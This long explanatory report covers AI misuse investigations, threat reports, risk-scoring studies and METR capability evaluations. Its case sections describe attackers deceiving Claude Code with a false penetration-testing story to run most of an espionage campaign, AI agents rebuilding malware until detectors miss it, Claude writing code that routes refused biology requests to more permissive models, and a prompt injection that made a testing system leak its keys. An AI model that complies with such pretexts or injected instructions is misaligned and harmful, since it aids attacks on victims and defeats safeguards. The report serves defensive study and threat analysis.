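Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. A hospital or law firm, for example, might want this to protect confidential information. A classifier can still read a request as it passes through and block it, but investigators may have no conversation to read later.

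If a developer does not store a customer's conversations, an investigator would typically still have the account's name, payment details and traffic volume, so she could link some accounts. She would have much less evidence of intent, and might be unable to tell which organisations an attacker had targeted. Engineers could not test a new detector on last month's conversations to find misuse they had missed. The problem is worse when the customer is a platform, because the developer may see only one respectable company and not the hundreds of people using its service.

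Anthropic found people exploiting this arrangement for biological research, and concluded that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires at least basic data retention and identity checks. The argument is plausible, but while keeping more data lets a developer investigate more, it also exposes people who have done nothing wrong and increases what a thief could take. Anthropic accuses two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude. While investigating, Anthropic learned of live passwords for a Russian government database, and of camera footage that a Moonshot user had loaded to track one person in Chengdu. None of these customers had knowingly given Anthropic any data.

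### GTG-1002: espionage run largely by an agent

Anthropic gives the groups it tracks code names beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". It described GTG-1002 in a November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out how large the operation was. It concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them.

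The attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it could carry out most of an intrusion by itself. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on authorised tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked routine. People chose the targets and made a handful of decisions in each campaign, such as whether to go from scouting a network to breaking in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

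Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also extended its detection to cover the new pattern of attack.

The false story about authorised testing shows why investigators look beyond single conversations. Few real penetration testers would have contracts with 30 unrelated organisations in several countries and test them at several requests a second, but investigators can only see this pattern by comparing sessions.

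By September 2026, Anthropic reported, the same way of operating had spread to every class of attacker that it investigated.

### GTG-20006: malware that agents rebuilt

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. At least one of the operators spoke Russian.

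Investigators identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They included ministries, embassies, military intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. The group was especially interested in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components, stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it.

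The group also broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotel guests, and used this access to try to infect the devices of people connected with Ukraine. It took over WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Its operations extended beyond the war to a government technology authority in North Africa, where it stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

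Normally, once defenders learn to recognise an attacker's malware, the attacker has to spend time and money on a new tool. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. If they were, other agents altered and rebuilt it until the detection stopped. The human operators mostly intervened to refine the agents' instructions. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because a capable attacker could, "at least in theory", change its tools faster than defenders can learn to spot them.

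Anthropic stopped the activity on its own service, strengthened its safeguards and published indicators of compromise. In its write-up, it does not explain how it first noticed the group, how many accounts it banned or how long the group had been using Claude by then. The group had already used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, so the investigation may have come late, even if it was excellent.

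### A grant application for work on a virus

A biologist's intent is often harder to judge than a password thief's. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which deliberately gives an organism a new or stronger property. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Mosquitoes carry this virus, which can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months.

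The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, so a content moderator could have closed the case at that point. Anthropic's investigators kept looking into it, partly because the application pointed to civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute.

The investigators found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero-retention service that hid what its customers wrote. But its developers did their own work with Claude through resellers and fake accounts that had no such protection, which probably helped the investigators a great deal. The developers had also set up a fallback that sent a competitor's model any requests Claude would refuse.

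Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed the authorities and the other affected AI developers. The operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that routed biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator's developers described the task as fixing excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit research material on chikungunya. Anthropic infers from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

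None of this shows that anyone wanted a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its cases intended harm. Similar experiments could help scientists develop vaccines or treatments, and chikungunya has no licensed treatment. The scientists may also not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The company withholds the names, institutions and countries of the scientists in its cases.

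The evasion shows that the users wanted Claude and knew they weren't supposed to have it, but it is weaker evidence that they meant harm. A scientist in a blocked country would have to hide her location even to ask about crop diseases. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The research material gives better grounds for suspicion, because it described the changes to the virus as removing functions when the original plan had been to add them. A harmless researcher tired of a sensitive filter might choose the same wording, though.

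Anthropic could act without settling the question. In two other cases, about venoms and toxins, it banned the researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region, which is much easier to prove than an intention to build a weapon. If a researcher at a recognised university in a supported country had made the same requests, investigators would have had to decide on the science and the institution alone, or restrict this kind of biology to users the company had already checked, as Anthropic now recommends.

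### What the developers publish

The three large developers that publish regular threat reports all describe selected cases, but their reports differ in scope. Anthropic's September 2026 report, which followed others in March, August and November 2025, covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (covertly using another company's model to train one's own). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical, so readers can't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic is also unusually frank about failures, including many cases where Claude complied with requests it should have refused.

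OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. Its notice for the February 2026 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), stresses that threat actors usually combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models for different parts of one operation. This limits what any single developer can find out, which is a good reason for developers to share what they know.

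Later in 2026 OpenAI also reported on individual cases. In August it said it had banned the accounts of scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked their new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The same month it reported that Russian accounts had used a fake index of national "sovereignty" to spread pro-Russian messages (Paganini, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, 2026).

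OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, of 8 October, covers two influence campaigns. In one, Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America with local employees who apparently did not know who they were working for. In the other, people using Iranian accounts invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with real news outlets. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign a five on a six-level scale of impact, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned or who ultimately ran either campaign. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI shared information on both campaigns with the authorities.

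The Russians had mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. In KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, says this attempt to save work helped to get them caught. The reports gave OpenAI's investigators a list of claimed achievements, but the list was unreliable because the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for. OpenAI therefore had to look for outside evidence, and could not confirm every claim. The operators said they had tricked schools into holding an event about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and OpenAI found a news report that one had taken place at a school in Peru.

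According to Anthropic, a social media company usually sees propaganda after somebody has posted it, whereas an AI developer may see it while people are still planning it but cannot follow it once it leaves the chat window. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both rely on public sources to judge how far a campaign got.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 8 September, which followed an edition in May, covers hostile uses of Google's own model, Gemini, and of other companies' AI tools. The next edition, of 16 November, reports that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of several agents. Because Google includes other companies' tools, it can describe attackers it has no power to ban. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly report on people they have caught on their own services, which gives them access to the conversations but leaves out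 everyone they failed to notice.

### Automating the investigator

Anthropic aims to fully automate attack investigations by 1 January 2027, partly to make them faster. According to Anthropic, a suspected ShinyHunters member went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. By comparison, the company needed ten days to map GTG-1002.

The other reason is that there are too many accounts for any team of people to read the history of each one. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that every week OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts that it links to attempts to copy its models.

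Software can probably do much of the evidence gathering. It can collect an account's records, search for other accounts with the same payment card, put events in order and draft a warning for a victim. A person can check each of these results fairly quickly. Software seems less suited to judging the chikungunya case, in which experts with all the available evidence could not establish what the scientists intended. If an automated investigator used the wrong criteria to identify a weapons programme, it would repeat the error across every similar account.

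Attackers might also try prompt injection, since an AI investigator has to read what suspects have written. Anthropic describes a criminal group that hid malicious instructions in material for another company's automated testing system, which then revealed its access keys. A suspect could plant a note saying that a client had authorised the work. Developers could reduce this risk by having the AI assemble the evidence and a person decide whether to ban the suspect, though this would be slower.

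### When investigators get it wrong

Even an accurate detector can flag more innocent users than threat actors if threat actors are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 1,000 of whom are threat actors, and its detector catches 99% of the threat actors and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 990 threat actors and about 10,000 innocent users, so roughly 10 in 11 of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A company should therefore not ban people because of a single flag.

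Security researchers are especially at risk of being banned by mistake, because they do many of the things that criminals do. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI deactivated the account of a researcher known as log4j. About two days earlier, log4j had posted about gaining full control of their own Samsung television to find out what data it collected. OpenAI's email mentioned only "Cyber Abuse" and did not identify the activity, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026). The researcher lost about $500 in credit. They said they had never used OpenAI's tools to look for vulnerabilities, and had only reverse-engineered software (worked out how a finished program functions) on their own machine.

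An OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, then said that nobody should lose an account simply for reverse-engineering a device. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that he called such blocks largely accidental and attributed them to the difficulty of drawing safety boundaries. OpenAI restored the account on 3 November, eleven days after the ban. It apologised and admitted that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

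Security researchers are difficult to tell from attackers, since a respectable record does not prove much. One suspected ShinyHunters member claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the member had also broken into and extorted, according to Anthropic. Developers can ask researchers to prove who they are in advance. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, verified defenders meet fewer refusals for work such as reverse engineering. CafeF could not establish whether the banned user log4j had applied to the programme. In November another banned user claimed to be in an OpenAI security access programme already, according to IT之家's *曝 ChatGPT 突现封号风波，200 美元 Pro 用户也遭殃*, though nobody has confirmed why OpenAI closed that account.

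Account linking can also go wrong. The same month, a paying ChatGPT user said that OpenAI had banned them for a connection to a previously closed account, which they denied having owned. OpenAI rejected the appeal after about an hour. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026) reports that another user said OpenAI had rejected two appeals automatically, one in about a minute. The complaints are unverified, and some of the bans may have been correct. But if the reported times are right, it is unlikely that a person re-examined weeks of activity before answering.

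Banned users can lose their saved conversations, notes and work, and the developers have published no common deadline for appeals, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*. Claude users have to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, which the system may not allow. Someone who opens a new account to keep working may break the rules, and will look to an investigator much like a returning criminal. As of late October, OpenAI had published no figures on bans like log4j's, so outsiders cannot tell whether eleven days was a long or short wait. Most banned users also lack an audience like log4j's, which complained loudly on their behalf.

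## What misuse data show about the help AI gives attackers

An attacker banned by a developer may have got a great deal of help from the model or almost none. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools, such as search engines, published malware, hired help or a rival model. Anthropic describes it as the extra harm an attacker caused by using AI, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack.

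Suppose a thief without AI needs ten days to break into a company, can attack only one company at a time, and gives up when she reaches an unfamiliar database. If a model cuts the work to two days, she gains speed. If it lets her attack five companies at once, she gains scale. If it gets her into the database, she gains depth.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, which estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm results. In a simplified version, multiplying these four factors gives the expected harm. If 100 attackers each try 10 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $50,000, the expected harm is $1 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, without enabling any new kind of attack, the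 expected harm rises to $3 million, an uplift of $2 million a year.

It is hard to estimate what attackers could achieve without AI. The paper relies on estimates from human experts and from language models simulating experts. Researchers can also run controlled tests in which some people get a model and others get only ordinary tools. A developer's logs can't provide this comparison because they record only what attackers did with the model.

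What a user does after a refusal occasionally hints at how much the model's help matters. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Later that month, according to CNA's *Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to plan influence op*, the user asked it to edit a status report on such a campaign, which suggests that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. But the user recorded that fewer than 150 of 50,000 posts had received more than 300 shares or comments, and the logs can't show whether ChatGPT would have improved on that.

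### The 832-account study

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's most detailed analysis of cyber misuse, covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares what each account did with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that security teams widely use. The catalogue divides attacks into tactics, which are goals, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. One tactic is lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others in the same network, and one technique for it is logging in to those machines remotely with stolen credentials.

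The team summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observed actions, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. For example, asking Claude to disguise a malicious file from antivirus software would count as an action under "obfuscated files or information".

Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About two thirds (560) used it to develop malware, and 84% used it to avoid detection or disable defences. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement.

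Guru and colleagues then gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts. The table shows how the score works for an invented account. Its owner tells Claude Code that he wants to steal passwords from a payroll company, hides his location and gets a working password stealer. Anthropic bans him before he uses it.

| Part of the score | What raises it | Invented account |
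|---|---|---|
| Threat (0–35) | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the account, attempts to evade detection | 21 |
| Vulnerability (0–35) | The model's capacity to enable the harm, and access through an API or an agentic coding tool | 27 |
| Impact (0–30) | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators | 7 |
| Total (0–100) | | 55 |

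His score of 55 is above the study's average of 46.8. He scores high on vulnerability because an agentic tool gave him working malware, and low on impact because he has no known victims.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want to notice someone who has built malware even if nobody has found a victim. If the invented account had scored zero for impact, it would still have 48 points. They acknowledge that the score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

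ARiES does not measure uplift either. The impact part comes closest, because investigators judge the consequences attributable to AI. But the invented thief could get the same 55 points whether Claude saved him a month of work or gave him a password stealer no better than one he could have downloaded in five minutes.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half-year to 56.1% in the second. Over the same period, attackers shifted their use of AI towards work inside networks they had already entered. Searching a network for user accounts became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common.

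The number of techniques an account used barely predicted its score. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill was a similarly weak predictor, and its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28. The least skilled accounts used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

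GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group that had Claude carry out most of its attacks, scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to the group's scaffold, which let Claude carry out one stage after another and decide what to try next. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration, so counting techniques can't distinguish a user who asks for 30 scripts from one whose agent carries out 30 steps of a live attack.

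### How far to trust the rise in risk

Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers carry out increasingly sophisticated operations more easily. The data are consistent with this conclusion, but also with other explanations.

The 832 accounts are not a random sample of attackers, or even of banned accounts. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to map, which may favour people who did a lot of their work with Claude. They also concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic extended its detection after finding GTG-1002, around the start of the second six months, and may have become better at catching the most worrying users.

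Suppose there are 1,000 attackers in each half-year, and 300 of them are medium risk or above. In the first half-year, the company catches and bans a fifth of the riskier group and a fifth of the rest, which gives 60 and 140 accounts. In the second, it catches half of the riskier group and still a fifth of the rest, which gives 150 and 140. The riskier share of banned accounts rises from 30% to 52%, although the attackers haven't changed.

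Claude also did part of the grading, judging each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. When Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade, the accounts stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and the top six did not change places. Other parts of the score may be a bigger problem. The vulnerability part depends on what the model can do, so scores could rise when Anthropic releases a better model, even if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Guru and colleagues also give techniques such as lateral movement the highest risk weight. The 54 accounts that used lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, but the gap between them and other accounts may come partly from that weight.

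"Medium risk or above" also sounds more alarming than it is. The American telecoms company Verizon published an earlier version of the analysis, covering 793 accounts over 11 months, in its annual breach report. Fewer than 1% of those accounts were high or critical risk, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026). The rise must therefore be mostly in medium-risk accounts, and a fairly small increase in typical scores could have moved many of them over the medium-risk threshold.

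Attackers who use several companies' models are also hard to score, because Anthropic sees only what they do with Claude. OpenAI found Chinese-speaking attackers using ChatGPT to research what they could automate with DeepSeek, but could not confirm whether they went ahead.

I expect some of the rise is real, because other evidence from 2026 points the same way. But the study can't show how much of it is real, or how much of the harm the attackers could have done without Claude.

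### Old playbooks or a new role for AI

OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn different conclusions from their investigations. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In September 2026 Anthropic described a change "from assistant to orchestrator", in which AI carries out or coordinates most of an attack.

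In a case involving a Russian-speaking malware developer, OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the developer abilities or ideas that public resources could not. Chinese-speaking attackers in another case mostly wanted to write phishing emails and fix their tools faster. They discussed fine details of encrypting their malware's communications but then used a simple fixed key.

Its February 2026 report described similar behaviour among scammers. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reports that a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men used ChatGPT to write advertisements and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers. The scammers seemed to be targeting hundreds of men at a time. Romance scams are old, but translation may make it easier to run one on that scale when supervisors and staff share no language.

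Anthropic's argument rests more on AI doing work that used to require skilled people. It reports that a hacktivist with stolen API keys and several criminals each sustained campaigns against many victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In one theft, an attacker collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. These are large gains in speed and scale, and probably in depth, even if every technique was familiar. However, the estimate of what the attackers would have needed without AI is the investigators' judgement, and Anthropic selected its most notable cases.

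The two companies may also have seen different behaviour because people used different products. In the study by Guru and colleagues, 80% of accounts misused Claude Code, which can run commands. OpenAI's models wrote code for the Russian-speaking developer but did not run any of the developer's tools, and OpenAI could not verify what happened outside its service.

Google's evidence supports parts of both accounts. Its investigators found a criminal who used a coding chatbot and a team of agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. But as of September 2026, Google had not seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

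Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that by November Google had found a system called exploit_agent on an attacker's exposed server. When a popular web application receives a security patch, the system compares the old and new code to find the flaw, writes an attack and launches it without a person's involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims, though that doesn't prove that exploit_agent stole it. A comment in the configuration file called the system a "pilot".

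Patched flaws suit this approach because the attacker knows roughly where to look. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* explains that a model can work from limited material, such as the code before and after the patch and the release notes, whereas finding an unknown flaw takes a much broader search.

Google still says the mechanics of these intrusions have not changed. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, says attackers mostly go after known, unfixed problems "just with much greater speed and scale", according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

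"Old playbooks" and "orchestrator" can both be accurate, because an agent can carry out a whole attack without using a new technique. There is now strong evidence that AI makes attacks faster and larger in scale, but little evidence that it gives attackers new methods. The main open question is how often AI lets unskilled people do what only experts could do before. Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skill users working inside live networks, but they had no comparable group without AI.

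All of this evidence also lags behind the strongest models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

### What breach investigations add

Breach investigations start from victims, so they can include attackers no AI developer has noticed. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed data breaches. The data come from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurers.

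Verizon's figures on attackers' use of AI are less independent, because they come from Anthropic's banned accounts. But Verizon usefully checked how much malware already existed for the techniques those accounts wanted help with. The median was 55 known examples. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concludes that AI is mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", in a passage that Munera quotes.

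This is the best quantitative support for the "old playbooks" view, but it measures only novelty, which is one part of uplift. A beginner may know that 55 password stealers exist and still be unable to adapt one to a particular company's network. If Claude adapts it for him, he gains depth even though the technique is years old.

The breach figures also show why speed may matter. Software flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before and more than any other route, according to Munera. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit, up from 32 days a year earlier.

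Suppose AI cuts the time needed to turn a patch into an attack from ten days to one. A company that patches after 43 days would be exposed for 42 days instead of 33, which is worse, but not drastically. A company that patches after a week would have been safe before, but would now be exposed for six days. In this example, the extra speed matters most for companies that used to patch in time.

Verizon's totals can't show whether AI caused the increase in attacks through software flaws. The typical organisation also had 50% more critical flaws to patch than the year before, which could explain much of the increase. The data also end in November 2025, before most of the 2026 cases that Anthropic and Google describe.

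Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025, according to Help Net Security. August may be an outlier, since NTN24 gives an average of 11 a month for earlier in 2026. AI-written attacks can also waste defenders' time even when they don't work. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online, and researchers had to check each one.

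### Misuse of open-weight models

None of these sources shows much about attackers who run open-weight models, meaning those with published weights, out of any developer's sight.

Some of these attackers have been discovered anyway. A Chinese espionage group that Google calls UNC6508 breaks into the cloud systems of North American universities, medical institutions and defence organisations and installs open models there, according to ynet's *גוגל*. The victims pay for the computing power, and the group avoids the monitoring on commercial services. The exploit_agent system was connected to both local and frontier models. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the influence operations OpenAI uncovered through the user who targeted Takaichi also ran DeepSeek and Qwen locally.

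Investigators found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed, and learned of the influence operations because a participant took the reports to ChatGPT. More careful attackers are probably missing from the data. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Hultquist says we can now safely assume every threat actor uses AI in some way. If he is right, developers' logs may cover only a small part of that use.

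Open models also change how much uplift can be attributed to a single developer. Suppose an intrusion takes ten weeks without AI, four with a free open model and two with Claude. AI saves the attacker eight weeks in total, but Claude saves only two compared with the free model, so banning him from Claude would delay him by two weeks. Anthropic could correctly say that its model added little, even though AI had made the attack five times as fast.

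Attackers seem to value commercial models. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, and that Google saw more buyers and more sellers. Attackers would have little reason to pay more if free models served them equally well. But some buyers may only want cheap access for ordinary work, so the price is at best a rough guide to how much attackers value these models.

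The blind spot also makes any future fall in misuse hard to interpret. If Anthropic repeated its study and found fewer dangerous accounts, its safeguards might have stopped the attackers, or they might have moved to models nobody monitors.

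## How the abilities of AI agents are measured

Developers run capability evaluations to learn what a new model could do for an attacker or on its own, since records of misuse cover only models that were already available. In these evaluations, testers give an agent tasks and measure how well it performs.

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a company. The task is to steal a particular file. The environment is a network of dummy machines, and the scaffold lets the model type commands and read the replies. The budget limits how many attempts the agent gets and how long it can work, typically measured in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). The scorer determines whether the agent succeeded, and could be a program that checks for a secret phrase from the file. The human baseline is how well people do on the same task.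 If security professionals need six hours, for example, that helps testers judge how impressive a success would be.

A score depends on all six parts, so testers can raise or lower it without changing the model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has published results from before and after a change to its tasks. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and corrected many others. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and random noise.

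METR also replaced the software that runs its tests. With the new software, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the old tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Of the five models METR compared, only o3 and the older GPT-4o had success rates that differed between the old and new software by more than chance would explain. The old scaffold probably suited those two slightly better, and Sonnet's gain may be due to chance.

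Extra attempts help less than one might expect. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the model would have solved about 96% within four. Instead, it kept failing most of the tasks it had failed on the first attempt. Allowing more computing power for each attempt can still matter a great deal. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, found that raising this limit changed how capable agents appeared, the difficulty of the tasks they solved, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A test with a low limit may therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

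The scorer matters because a program can check only some of what people care about. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, warns that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole. For example, an agent's code might pass every automatic test and still be too messy for a colleague to accept. The environment can matter too, since an agent with internet access might download a tool it would otherwise have to write.

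The choice of human baseline affects how an agent's results should be interpreted, but not which tasks it passes or fails. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, who have not seen the tasks before. Somebody who already knew the code would probably finish sooner. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

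### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The suite it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR runs each model several times on each task and records whether it passes. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from four to eight.

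The curve is logistic, which means it has an S-shape, falling from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones. The formula that METR (2026) set out in a March analysis is equivalent to this:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any value of β.

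On the original suite, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. For p to be 80% at 27 minutes, (27/289)^β must equal 1/4, so β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386/2.371, or about 0.58. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, (480/289)^0.58 is about 1.34, so p is 1/2.34, or about 43%. On the same curve, the model has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour one. A model with a horizon of just under five hours therefore has a reasonable chance of completing much longer tasks, but also fails many short ones.

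The 43% estimate is imprecise. METR's confidence interval for the 289-minute horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and with the same slope those limits would give chances of 30% and 64% on the eight-hour task. In 2026, METR also found that its fitting method had penalised steep slopes, which made the curves too flat and the horizons of strong models too long. The true chance is therefore probably a little lower than 43%.

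The 43% would also be an average across eight-hour tasks, so the model's chance on any one of them could be higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI systems, though the assumption worked fairly well outside that range. Models could therefore progress from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes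 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Why the measure fails above 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the model usually fails, and it was running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

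The human times for the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones that METR has overestimated, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was already close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally. In its March analysis, METR recalculated the horizon under several other assumptions.

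| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
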